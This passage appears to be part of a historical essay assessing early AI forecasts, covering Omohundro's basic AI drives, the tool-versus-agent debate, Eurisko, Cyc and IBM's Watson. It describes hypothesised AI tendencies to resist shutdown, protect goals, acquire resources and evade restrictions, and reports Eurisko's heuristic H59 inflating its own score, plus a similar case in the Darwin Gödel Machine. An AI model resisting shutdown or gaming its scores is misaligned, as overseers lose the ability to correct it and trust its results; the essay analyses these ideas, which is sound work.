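Yudkowsky therefore looked for indirect evidence. One argument for a low k is that most search problems grow exponentially, so effort *w* yields only about log(*w*) improvement. A million units of effort would then give about 13.8 units, and reinvesting those would raise the next result by only about 0.00001. Against this, he pointed out that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also argued that human science has advanced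 even though scientists couldn't use their discoveries to build themselves better brains, as an AI could.

The evolutionary evidence counts against the idea that better minds are always exponentially harder to produce. It is much weaker evidence about whether a particular program could find the next improvement to itself, since natural selection and a programmer search in very different ways. The theory couldn't identify a dangerous design. Yudkowsky was nevertheless confident that an intelligence explosion would happen, though much less confident about when, and he wrote that nobody could know even the decade.

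### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro thought he could predict what a self-improving system would do without knowing its design. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes several "drives", by which he meant tendencies that would appear in advanced AI systems unless their designers counteracted them. He presented the argument at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, and the transcript is *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009).

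His example was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. If it is capable enough to reason about the consequences of its actions, several things follow:

- It will try to improve itself, because a faster algorithm helps it in every future game.
- It will protect its goal, because a future version that wanted something else would play less chess.
- It will resist being turned off, since a robot that is off plays no chess.
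- It will acquire computers, energy and materials, because these help with almost any goal.

Omohundro also expected an AI system to work around any restriction. If its programmers gave it an aversion to changing its own code, it could build another program to do the forbidden thinking. He thought it was hopeless to try to stop such systems from improving themselves, and that people should concentrate on giving them good goals.

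The argument works best for a system that pursues one fixed goal, plans far ahead and understands its own situation. It is hard to see why such a system would allow itself to be turned off. But Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes actions to achieve a goal, so the definition already contains much of the conclusion. Drexler (2019) later objected to this way of thinking in *Reframing Superintelligence*, pointing out that studies of superintelligence had typically assumed a rational agent maximizing a utility function, an idea that began as an idealized model of human decision-makers.

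Omohundro applied his argument to neural networks, theorem provers, genetic algorithms and every system the conference speakers had discussed. He deserves credit for including neural networks in 2008. However, someone deciding whether to watch neural networks or Cyc could not have used his argument to choose, because he expected the same of both once they were powerful enough.

The drive to self-improve also conflicts with the drive to protect one's goals. Omohundro noticed this and expected systems to study themselves carefully before changing anything. Salib (2024) took the point much further in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. An AI that makes paperclips might build a more capable successor and copy its goal into it. If the goal counts only the paperclips that each machine makes itself, the successor would be a stronger competitor for the same steel. Salib argued that an AI in this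 position has the same reasons to fear a better AI that humans have. He predicted that progress would pause around the human level, "at least if AIs have their way", until AI systems learned to make their successors share their goals.

AI progress at Anthropic had sped up by late 2026 rather than paused. But this is little evidence against Salib or for Omohundro, because both were asking what an AI would choose to do, and people were still making the important decisions. Claude works on its successors because Anthropic's staff assign it the work. Even the coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine edited themselves because researchers had written a loop that prompted them to.

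### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned whether advanced AI needed goals. According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he raised the idea in a 2011 exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He developed it in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument.

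Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best one. The driver can ignore it. Karnofsky called such a program a tool. An agent would do the same calculation but carry out the best action itself. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can replace "do this" with "show this to the user", and the program has no reason to deceive anyone. *Tools versus agents*, a later post on the dispute, gives the example of asking an AI to prevent human suffering. A tool might list two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases, and a person would choose between them.

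He also doubted that general AI would come from a program rewriting its own code. Self-improving algorithms sounded powerful but had not led to many "explosions" in software. He expected the ability to improve AI to arrive with general intelligence or after it. By then, people would already have a powerful tool that could help with safety work.

Yudkowsky replied at length later in 2012. He agreed that a tool might turn out to be the best design, but made three main objections to treating it as an obvious solution:

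- Much software already acts without asking. A car's stability control doesn't suggest that the driver brake one wheel, and trading programs place orders far too quickly for human approval.
- People can't check the most valuable advice. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence that it says will produce a cure for cancer, the user may have no way to verify this and must either trust it or give up the benefit.
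- Even presenting a plan involves choosing what effect to have on the user. An AI that scores its answers by how accurate the user's beliefs become could tell a patient, truthfully, that death is certain, and the patient might then commit suicide. The prediction would be correct and the result terrible.

Other commenters objected more simply that people would turn tools into agents because agents are more useful. Karnofsky had already considered this and argued that anyone reckless enough to do so for power would also ignore the Singularity Institute's safety theories, so security against such people was the better protection.

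Early language models were tools in Karnofsky's sense, since they produced text and a person decided what to do with it. He was right that very general systems could take this form, without an explicit utility function and without rewriting themselves. He was also right about the order of events, because language models had broad abilities for several years before they did much to speed up AI research.

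But developers soon turned language models from tools into coding agents, which carry out the steps they propose. As the commenters had predicted, they did so because an agent that fixes a bug is worth more to most customers than a tool that explains how to fix it. Most of the builders were ordinary software developers rather than reckless people seeking power.

Karnofsky's hope for transparency was too optimistic. He thought, though not with high confidence, that intelligence involves listing possible actions and scoring them before acting, so people could inspect the scores. A language model generates text a piece at a time and has no such list to inspect. His claim that a tool is safer than an otherwise similar agent is still plausible, because a person can refuse each action, but this gives little protection if people routinely give up the chance to refuse.

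### Which sign to look for

Karnofsky reported that many people found it intuitive that general AI would almost certainly come from a program rewriting its own source code. The idea of a seed AI encouraged the same expectation. Someone who used self-rewriting as the warning sign in 2010 would have ranked systems in almost the reverse of the right order. The Gödel machine would have been at the top, with Eurisko, which could change its own rules but stalled, not far below. Neural networks would have been near the bottom, because training changes only the numbers inside them, by a procedure that people wrote.

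Yudkowsky's own definition of self-improvement was better than this. It included an AI that writes a successor, designs a better chip factory or earns money to rent more computers. He also described a possibility close to what happened, in which human researchers have to do nearly all the work of improving an AI until it can do computer science. In another of his scenarios, an AI makes less intelligent improvements than human scientists but tries many more of them. That resembles the agents of 2026, which run many experiments but are weaker at choosing problems.

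He considered other possibilities too, and his best guess was that an explosion would need much more than an improved compiler but significantly less than a very fast copy of the mathematician John von Neumann. Still, the theorists were right that the ability to do AI research would matter a great deal, as Good had argued in 1965. This was a reason to watch language models once they began writing useful code, around 2020. In 2010 it was no reason to single out neural networks, since no system of the time could do such work. Yudkowsky wished he knew the top warning sign that a project was about to take off, but he doubted that strong evidence about it would be available.

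## Eurisko, the program that rewrote its own rules

Eurisko was the best working example for people who expected danger from self-rewriting programs. Douglas Lenat began it in 1976, and more than thirty years later Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. In 2009, LessWrong users argued about whether anyone should rebuild it. Readers can now check that argument against Lenat's description of the program and against its source code, which turned up in 2023.

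### From AM to Eurisko

Eurisko grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford University. He gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for making new concepts out of old ones. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's account that draws on an interview with Lenat, describes how AM reached the prime numbers. One heuristic was to study the reverse of any interesting operation, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look for extreme cases, which led it to numbers with only two divisors.

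After AM had made about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. It started defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat thought that heuristics written for sets were a poor fit for arithmetic, and he wanted a program that could find better ones itself.

Lenat explained in his 1983 paper *EURISKO* why this took him years. AM worked by altering the short pieces of Lisp code that defined its concepts. Lisp suits mathematics so well that a small change often gave another sensible concept. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a list of lists. But a heuristic could take up more than a page of Lisp, and the same kind of change almost always ruined it. Lenat solved this by splitting each heuristic into many short, labelled entries. As the average piece of code shrank from 60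 lines to 3, the altered heuristics began to work.

### How Eurisko ran

Eurisko stored everything as a record with labelled entries, whether it was a weapon in a game, a mathematical operation or a heuristic. A heuristic's record included the conditions for using it, the actions to take, the name of its creator, and its "worth", a score from 0 to 1,000 that changed with its results. Since heuristics had the same format as everything else, one heuristic could edit another. The program ran in a loop:

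1. Choose a topic, such as games or number theory. Each topic had its own agenda, a list of tasks ranked by the reasons for doing them.
2. Take the top task, such as finding examples of prime numbers that are also palindromes.
3. Run the heuristics that apply to the task, within limits on time and memory.
4. Record what worked and how long it took, and add any follow-up tasks to the agenda.

In one run, a heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic recommended generalizing anything with such a record. Eurisko made a copy of H12 with "and" changed to "or" in one of its conditions. The copy came up much more often but was truly relevant no more often than the original. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One of them, a rule against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, became a permanent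 part of the system.

This is a small case of recursive self-improvement, because the program had improved the way it made further changes. But the gains were small. In mathematics, Lenat started Eurisko with about 200 concepts and ran it for about 500 hours. It considered another thousand concepts, of which 200 were interesting and only 11 were valuable new heuristics. None of the new heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory.

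Lenat had also made the main loop editable so that Eurisko could improve its own control code. He reported that this "has always resulted in bugs", which he blamed partly on the program's "inadequate mastery of programming". Eurisko was slightly more successful at editing its other code. Lisp has a fast test for whether two things are the same object and a slower one for whether they have the same contents. Eurisko occasionally improved its code by replacing the slow test with the fast one, but most of these replacements introduced bugs.

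### The heuristic that claimed credit

One of the first heuristics Eurisko produced, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what it was doing so well. After watching it closely, he found that H59 added its name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth. Heuristics could edit ordinary safeguards too, so Lenat finally put a small amount of code where the rest of the system could not change it.

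Another heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic Eurisko had made. Luckily, the program had made this one too, and deleted it early on.

Eurisko tried many variations and kept those that scored well, so it kept H59, which raised its own score without doing anything useful. This involved no plan to deceive anyone. One of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents raised its score in a similar way some forty years later. H59 was a good reason to worry about how self-modifying programs measure success, but not a sign that Eurisko was about to become powerful.

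### Winning at Traveller

Eurisko's most famous success came in a tournament for the space war game Traveller. Players used long rulebooks to design a fleet of up to 100 ships on a budget of a trillion credits. Each ship involved about 50 choices, such as the thickness of its armor. The battles were tactically simple, so the better design usually won.

Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand, along with a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle, and turned the differences between winner and loser into heuristics for the next design. One heuristic was to choose a nearly extreme value. The process took about 10,000 battles and 1,300 hours of computer time. Each morning Lenat reviewed the night's results, deleting heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. He credited the win about 60% to himself and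 40% to Eurisko, and wrote that neither could have won alone.

Eurisko's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, the opponent destroyed 15 of Eurisko's ships in the first exchange of fire and lost 5 of its own. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the opponent had one.

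Eurisko's fleet also included a tiny, agile ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. If the battle went badly, this ship could hold the front line while the others withdrew for repairs, and then the battle could start again. Eurisko found the idea by accident, when a lifeboat survived round after round of a simulated battle.

Eurisko's fleet won the 1981 tournament, although Lenat had never played the game. The organizers then changed the rules and published the final version only a week or so before the 1982 event. Many of the old designs were useless under the new rules, but some of the heuristics still applied, and Lenat won again with a new fleet. According to Johnson, the organizers told Lenat that they would discontinue the tournaments if he won a third time, so he stopped entering.

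Lenat was modest about Eurisko's discoveries, which were loopholes in the game's rules rather than principles of naval warfare. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew, at 100.

### Why Eurisko stalled

According to *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987), AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but no automated super-mathematicians followed. Eurisko did not produce them either. Lenat's results suggest that this was partly because it did well only in certain subjects. Apart from Traveller, it did its best work designing three-dimensional computer chips, where it found a simple device that performed two logical operations at once. Traveller and three-dimensional chip design were both new fields with few human experts,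 and in both the program could test a design with little effort. About one in 500 plausible chip devices was useful, and Lenat noted that a rate of one in a billion would have put the task out of reach in the 1980s. A program trying to design a better AI had no comparable rulebook or simulator to test its designs against.

Yudkowsky gave a more general explanation in a 2008 debate with Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He said Eurisko's improvements led to too few further improvements, so that his multiplier k was well below 1. He thought this unsurprising, because the program made its changes either blindly or by following simple rules. It lacked what he called "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most bad options without trying them.

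Lenat also came to think that the program needed more knowledge. According to LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on Eurisko, he originally started Cyc to supply it.

These explanations are compatible. Eurisko could make a change and measure the result, but it had little basis for choosing a good change. The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some later evidence for this view. Its edits come from a language model already trained on a great deal of code, and many of them helped, whereas Eurisko's changes to its control code had only produced bugs.

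Yudkowsky drew the much bolder conclusion that any process good at developing other processes should either flatline or FOOM when turned on itself, according to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*. He considered the chance of progress at anything like a human pace "unbelievably low". Eurisko flatlined, which fits his prediction. The doubled pace of progress at Anthropic by late 2026 looks more like the outcome he considered so unlikely, but people still run much of that process, so it isn't a clean test of an AI left to improve itself.

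### The 2009 argument about rebuilding it

*Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a LessWrong post by a programmer in Russia, complained that in nearly thirty years nobody had confirmed Lenat's results or even seriously tried to. This was an overstatement, since Haase had reworked Eurisko's design in the 1980s in a program called Cyrano. But Lenat had never released the source code, and the programmer couldn't work out the main loop after half an hour of reading Lenat's papers. The post proposed that LessWrong's programmers build an open-source version.

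Yudkowsky wrote that he was "glad the source code isn't published" and that rebuilding Eurisko would do the human species no service. He thought a safe self-improving AI would have to modify itself precisely, which required a precise theory of intelligence. Eurisko instead threw together whatever worked, an approach he thought would end in "shattered planets" if people followed it far enough. He did not claim that Eurisko itself went that far, only that "it's a first step along that path".

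Another user asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that an exciting result was so close to a disaster. He answered that it depended how exciting the result was, and that he didn't know the space of self-modifying programs very well. But he thought anything even marginally more impressive than all previous attempts had a "noticeable subjective probability" of going badly wrong. This warning was much stronger than the one about the path, because it applied to whatever the programmers might build next.

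A user called rwallace replied that Eurisko's changes to itself were fairly trivial and that Lenat could easily have made them by hand. In rwallace's view, its impressive discoveries were in Traveller, a puzzle whose rules Lenat had typed in, so they counted as machine learning rather than self-improvement. Someone objected that Eurisko had applied its improvements when the rules changed in 1982, but rwallace answered that substantially the same strategy had won before and after the change.

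Lenat's paper mostly supports rwallace. Swapping one equality test for another is a trivial change, and the more ambitious edits to the control code failed. But rwallace was only partly right about the fleets. Both relied on small weapons rather than large ones. Most ships in the 1981 fleet were slow and armored, while most in the 1982 fleet were very fast and had no armor. Some of what Eurisko learned was therefore general enough to still work after the rules changed, though only within one game.

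Another user, asciilifeform, doubted that Eurisko had done what Lenat reported, since nobody else had seen any of the code, and called it a "mechanical Turk", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a person hidden inside. The comparison was unfair to Lenat, who had openly given himself the larger share of the credit, though that share was only an estimate that nobody could check.

Someone else pointed out that the invention of computers was also a first step on the path Yudkowsky described, so Eurisko deserved no special mention. Another user thought the next step might well be rebuilding Eurisko, but could also be running a neural network on a supercomputer.

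In the same thread, rwallace argued that warnings like Yudkowsky's were themselves dangerous. Humanity could not survive indefinitely on one planet with shrinking resources, rwallace argued, and needed much smarter software to develop the technology to leave, an opportunity that might not last beyond the century. rwallace suggested that a young researcher who might have rebuilt Eurisko and learned something crucial had perhaps read that it could blow up the world and taken a job making video games instead.

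One person who replied split this argument into six claims and gave each a probability. The lowest, 1%, went to the claim that fear of dangerous AI would be what stopped the crucial research. The product of the six probabilities was about 1 in 50,000. The exact figure means little, but the 1% claim was indeed the weak point. AI advanced very quickly over the next seventeen years despite the warnings, and the advances did not depend on anyone rebuilding Eurisko.

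### The Traveller proposal and the recovered code

In 2013 another LessWrong post, *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, suggested a safer way to find out whether Eurisko was special. It proposed designing a fleet with ordinary machine learning and genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection. If these techniques could match Lenat's fleet, the win would be evidence about Traveller more than about Eurisko. If they could not, Eurisko might be special after all. The post did not report a result.

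The post's author suspected that anyone could win Traveller by simulating enough battles. Commenters offered other explanations for Lenat's success. One compared Traveller with the board game Risk. When people could play Risk on a computer in the 1980s, they played many more games and soon noticed how much it helped to control Australia early on. Automating the dice and bookkeeping alone might have given Lenat a similar advantage. Others thought that Lenat was playing to win while many of his opponents came for the role-playing, and that his own share of the work was probably more than 60%.

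Some evidence suggests that Eurisko's heuristics did contribute to its success. Traveller's designers had also used a computer model, and had concluded from it that the best fleet was about 20 huge ships. In a separate simulation of biological evolution, Lenat found that random mutations made almost no progress, while mutations guided by heuristics made rapid progress. A fair test for Traveller would simulate the same number of battles with and without Eurisko's heuristics, and nobody would remove bad heuristics each morning.

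Such a test became much more practical once the source code was found. In later years Lenat told people he had kept no copy. He died in August 2023, and that November White_Flame described finding the programs in SAILDART, an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. White_Flame had noticed file names in Lenat's doctoral thesis and searched for them. The files had been password-protected while Lenat was alive. In 2024 another programmer, seveno4, got Eurisko running "with almost no changes" in Medley Interlisp, a modern revival of the Lisp system it was written for.

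The recovered code shows that Eurisko was a real program. It can't show how much Lenat contributed each morning, because that depended on what he did with the program's results.

### Scoring the judgments

Yudkowsky was right that Eurisko's self-improvement did not go far enough to be dangerous. Correctly judging that a system of the period was not dangerous deserves little credit, but he also had good reasons. He thought Eurisko lacked the understanding to choose good changes to itself, and Lenat's paper supports this view.

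Yudkowsky may have been more worried about Eurisko earlier. In a 2024 Hacker News discussion started by wodow, one user remembered a much younger Yudkowsky warning that Lenat should have seen a "non-zero chance" of a sudden takeoff when he first ran the program. This is a recollection from decades later, and the claim is too vague to score, because even a one-in-a-billion chance is non-zero.

Yudkowsky's warning about programs slightly more impressive than Eurisko is easier to check. People have since built many self-modifying programs that outperform Eurisko, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors, and none has escaped human control and begun runaway self-improvement. Suppose there have been twenty, and that a "noticeable" probability meant 5% for each. The chance that all twenty would be harmless is then about 36%, compared with about 98% if the probability was 0.1% each.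 The record is therefore weak evidence against the warning if Yudkowsky meant several percent, and almost no evidence against it if he meant a small fraction of one percent.

There is even less evidence on whether he was right to be glad that the code was secret. People have been able to download and run Eurisko since the recovery without any known harm, but this is weak evidence because far more capable AI was already widely available by then, so publishing an old program added little danger. Haase's Cyrano is somewhat better evidence, because it was a rebuilt version of Eurisko made when Eurisko was still impressive, and it did not lead to runaway self-improvement either.

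The claim about the line of design is harder to judge, because "that path" could mean two things. If the phrase meant programs that improve a collection of symbolic heuristics, as Eurisko did, the claim has held up poorly, because work on such programs stalled and the systems that were speeding up AI research by 2026 were based on neural networks.

Yudkowsky's own explanation suggests that he meant the path more broadly, as building AI by trial and error without a precise theory of how it works. If so, he was right about how the most important systems would be developed. Researchers built language models largely by trying things and keeping what worked, and nobody had the precise theory that he thought safety required. But the same description fits almost everything that people were building in 2009, including Cyc, so it was a reason to worry about the whole field but didn't help anyone judge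 which part would get there first.

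## Cyc and IBM's Watson, systems built on stored knowledge

Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to supply the knowledge that he thought Eurisko had lacked. Expert systems had a similar gap. Lenat liked to point out that a medical program given a description of a rusty old car might diagnose measles, because it lacked the fact that cars don't catch diseases. He wanted people to write down the common sense that such programs were missing.

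*Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a history of the project on the plan's second stage. Once people had primed the "knowledge pump" with millions of facts and rules, Lenat expected Cyc to start learning by reading ordinary text and running its own scientific experiments. This would have been a kind of recursive self-improvement, even though Cyc looks like a very large encyclopedia, because what it learned would help it learn more.

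### Facts, rules and the inference engine

Cyc has a knowledge base, which holds statements in a formal language, and an inference engine, which reasons with them. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the 2008 debate, explains that Cyc represents the belief that Bob works as an engineer by linking an entry for Bob to an entry for engineers through a relation called "works-as". Many of Cyc's statements are too obvious for an encyclopedia. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), they include that an apple falls if you let go of it, that an apple is not bigger than a person, and that a person can't throw an apple into space.

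The inference engine combines such statements into chains of proof. Suppose someone has entered that Newton is a person, that every person is bigger than every apple, and that Pippin is an apple. If a user asks whether Newton is bigger than Pippin, the engine finds the rule, checks that Newton and Pippin fit it, and answers yes. It can also list the statements it used, so the user can check the reasoning. But if nobody has entered a rule about the sizes of people and apples, and no other chain of rules leads to the answer, the engine can't answer the question.

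### Hanson and Yudkowsky on Cyc

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky praised Eurisko and wrote that its creator, Lenat, had then started "wasting his life on Cyc". Hanson replied in the post "I Heart Cyc" (in Hanson and Yudkowsky) that anyone who admired Eurisko so much should take Lenat's conclusions seriously. Lenat had concluded that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and that a better architecture wouldn't help much until someone supplied the knowledge.

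Hanson found this plausible. He knew that people complained about Cyc's logical notation and its secrecy, but he thought no other knowledge base came close to it in size and scope. He predicted that serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge, even into other architectures, if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat believed.

Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. In his view its entries looked like knowledge only because people had given them English names. He proposed a test for any supposed AI: replace all the English names with meaningless symbols and see what the program can still do. Applied to the example about Newton, the test gives this:

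| As people entered it | After the replacement |
|---|---|
| Newton is a person | G1 is a G2 |
| Every person is bigger than every apple | Every G2 G3 every G4 |
| Pippin is an apple | G5 is a G4 |
| Conclusion: Newton is bigger than Pippin | Conclusion: G1 G3 G5 |

The inference engine works equally well on both columns, but nothing in the right-hand column is about apples. The person reading the names supplied the connection to fruit. G1 could just as well be Jupiter, G2 a planet, G3 "is heavier than", G4 a moon and G5 Europa.

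Yudkowsky pointed out that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would pass the test, since it would play the same moves even if the bishop had a different name. He allowed that Cyc might understand the word "four", because a few axioms about counting are enough to define it, but he thought the rest was "bogus".

Hanson objected that the test would also make a person look ignorant. If someone replaced every word you spoke or heard with a new symbol, you could no longer hold a conversation. This is true, but you could still peel an apple. Cyc could only take in and give out statements, so it had no other way to show that it knew what an apple was. Hanson accepted that conversation is a limited ability, but thought it might be a good one to develop first. Yudkowsky replied that a trainer could teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France" without teaching it any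 geography, and that a chimpanzee's brain was far more sophisticated than Cyc.

The test looks more decisive than it is because the example is so small. Each further statement rules out some of the other readings. If G2s also eat G4s, and G4s grow on trees, the symbols can't refer to planets and moons. Language models take this much further. A model receives each word, or piece of a word, as an arbitrary number, and it would learn just as much if its developers shuffled the numbers before training. Yet language models have a great deal of usable knowledge about apples, most of it from text. So the test shows that English labels add nothing, but not that a program can't learn about the world from relations among symbols. Cyc more likely failed because it had only the relations that people thought of and typed in, while a language model picks up countless regularities that nobody would think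 to write down.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about Cyc's promise, but both thought it was harmless. Yudkowsky said he would not fear it even if it had a million programmers and a computer the size of a moon, as long as its architecture stayed the same. Hanson found it hard to see how a program that only drew conclusions and asked questions could be very dangerous, however much it knew. His reason was weaker because it depended on the program staying limited to those activities, and developers later lifted the same restriction on language models.

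By 2011 Hanson had partly conceded. He wrote that Cyc had a lot of content but "still doesn't learn fast", and suggested that it might need more content or that Lenat had chosen the wrong content or format. He still held the broader view that content matters more than architecture. In the same year, Yudkowsky said the case for Cyc had been "incrementally more and more falsified".

### What became of Cyc

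In 1986 Lenat told *Time* magazine that Cyc would need 350 person-years of work to even approach success. His Dignity Memorial obituary, *Douglas Lenat*, reports that he and his collaborators eventually spent more than 2,000. In *Cyc*, Liu puts the total at 30 million rules and $200 million, or about $7 a rule, and finds no evidence that the result had general intelligence. Cyc never began learning on its own as planned, and people were still writing its rules four decades after the project began.

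The company Lucid began selling Cyc's technology in 2016, partly, Lenat said, because of the "doneness of Cyc". Cyc never became widely used. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram called it "a magnificent experiment" but admitted that he had never managed to use it himself. Lenat's company, Cycorp, still appears to have customers, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, and it advertises that users can audit Cyc's conclusions, unlike a neural network's.

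Some researchers still want something like Cyc. According to PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat*, Lenat spent part of his last year writing a paper with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus on what newer AI could learn from Cyc. In *A community‐driven vision for a new knowledge resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and Bennett (2025) argue that AI still lacks a general source of knowledge that people can verify, and that language models have gaps in their knowledge. Their argument might justify building a reference work for AI systems to consult, but it offers little support for Lenat's original idea that entering enough facts would let a system start teaching itself.

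Yudkowsky was right about this kind of design. The leading AI systems did not import Cyc's knowledge, although Hanson had expected serious projects to do so. Yudkowsky's judgment was also useful, because it would have given anyone who believed it in 2008 a reason to stop watching Cyc.

### How Watson answered a question

IBM wanted a public success like Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and an executive suggested the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues cover almost any subject and are full of puns. In 2006 David Ferrucci, who went on to lead the project, tried IBM's existing question-answering system on 500 old clues. The system's confidence was rarely high enough for it to answer, and only 15% of the answers it gave were right, according to *What Is I.B.M.’s Watson?* (Thompson, 2010).

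Entering knowledge by hand, as Cyc's staff did, would not have worked for Watson. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports that a sample of 20,000 clues required 2,500 types of answer, and that the 200 most common types covered less than half the clues. Watson could find the answer by database lookup alone for fewer than 2% of the clues. Its builders instead gave it encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, and wrote programs to find answers in ordinary text. Watson had no internet connection during a game.

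Take the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." Watson handled it in six steps:

1. **Question analysis.** Watson parsed the clue and worked out what kind of answer it needed, in this case a man. It split complicated clues into parts. For a clue about the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations, it would first find the four countries and then compare them.
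2. **Candidate answers.** It searched its texts in several ways and collected a few hundred possible answers, including "Nixon" and "Ford". For about 85% of clues, the right answer was among the top 250. If it was missing, nothing later could rescue the question.
3. **Filtering.** Quick checks reduced the list to about 100.
4. **Evidence scoring.** Watson searched again with each candidate added to the clue, and found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 scoring programs then assessed the evidence. One that counted shared words gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score. Another compared the structure of the sentences and favored Nixon, since he was the one who received the pardon. Others checked dates and geography.
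5. **Confidence.** Watson merged duplicates, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined the scores into an estimate of how likely each answer was to be right. It had learned how much weight to give each score from old clues with known answers.
6. **Betting.** Watson pressed the buzzer only if its confidence was high enough, given the state of the game. When the rules let it choose a stake, it used statistical models of how the rest of the game might go.

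The date checks helped with a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594. Watson's two best candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and the checks ruled out Thoreau because he was born in 1817.

Early versions of Watson took two hours to answer one question on a single processor. Spreading the work over 2,500 processor cores cut this to three to five seconds. By 2010, Watson was right about 85% of the time on the 70% of clues where it was most confident, which was in the range of human champions.

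### Ferrucci's shrinking gains

A core team of about 20 people, not Watson itself, found these improvements. They ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years, each using about 2,000 hours of processor time on average. When Watson got a clue wrong, people worked out why and wrote or adjusted a program. For example, one clue about a 1918 headline asked what had reached an end that deserved an exclamation point. An early version of Watson answered "a sentence" instead of "World War I", and the team responded partly by giving dates more weight.

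Improvements to Watson became smaller over time. A LessWrong user quoted Ferrucci as saying that a new algorithm at first improved performance by 10% or 15%, but that "now it'll be like half a percent is a good improvement". At that rate, the team needed 20 to 30 new algorithms to match the gain from one early algorithm. Ferrucci (2013) later explained that the remaining problems were the hardest.

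The LessWrong user thought this supported Hanson, who expected AI to advance through many small gains, over Yudkowsky, who expected a few big insights. Hanson cited Watson for the same purpose in 2011. Watson shows that a team can reach champion level at a hard task by adding up small contributions. However, Ferrucci and colleagues considered the architecture that combined Watson's techniques far more important than any one technique. The gains also had to shrink somewhat, because a system that is right 85% of the time can improve by only 15 percentage points. And because people made the improvements, the slowdown is weak evidence of how fast a system could improve itself.

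### The match and the reaction to it

Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter in a match that aired on February 14–16, 2011, finishing with $77,147 to Jennings's $24,000 and Rutter's $21,600. Part of the margin came from the buzzer, which Watson could press within about ten milliseconds. In one round it buzzed before both men on 24 of 30 clues. Watson also made strange mistakes. The last clue of one game, in the category "U.S. Cities", described a city with one airport named after a World War II hero and another after a World War II battle. Watson answered Toronto instead of Chicago.

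Many people discussed the significance of Watson's win, and the organizers of an expert survey that winter had even asked participants whether Watson would win. Communications of the ACM quoted an industry analyst who called Watson the most significant breakthrough of the century. Ray Kurzweil argued that only people had been able to understand the nested structures of language, and that Watson was a "stunning example" of computers acquiring this ability.

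Ben Goertzel, who led the OpenCog project, was more careful. In *Watson* (Goertzel, 2011), he asked whether IBM's system was a "supercharged search engine" or a "prototype robot overlord", and answered that it was much closer to the first. He thought human intelligence also involves abilities such as visual imagination and learning without words, and that a design like Watson's "barely scratches the surface". But he expected the technologies behind the system to play a part in human-level AI eventually.

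Goertzel was right about the existing system, which was easier to judge, and partly right about the technologies. Statistical learning from huge amounts of text became central to AI, but Watson's many separate programs for parsing and scoring did not, because language models learned to do most of that work within a single network. Goertzel was also "wholly confident" that within ten years Watson's descendants would do what Watson did without stupid mistakes. By 2021 the best question-answering systems were language models, which came from a different line of design and still made many stupid mistakes.

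In a blog discussion, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) joked that Watson had changed his best guess for the arrival of the singularity from 5,000 years to 4,000, and said he had made up both numbers. He also argued, more seriously, that if nobody could have built Watson ten years earlier, that was good news for AI, because it suggested the field had been short of computing power and memory rather than some fundamental understanding of the brain. One of his readers had noted that Watson's hardware could do about 80 trillion calculations a second, while the fastest supercomputer of late 2000 could do about 5 trillion.

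Aaronson's reasoning was better than most of what people wrote about Watson that month. He used Watson as evidence about what was holding AI back. This evidence suggested a shortage of compute, which fits what happened with neural networks soon afterward. But his reasoning didn't point to neural networks in particular, and as he said himself, it depended on whether Watson had needed so much hardware.

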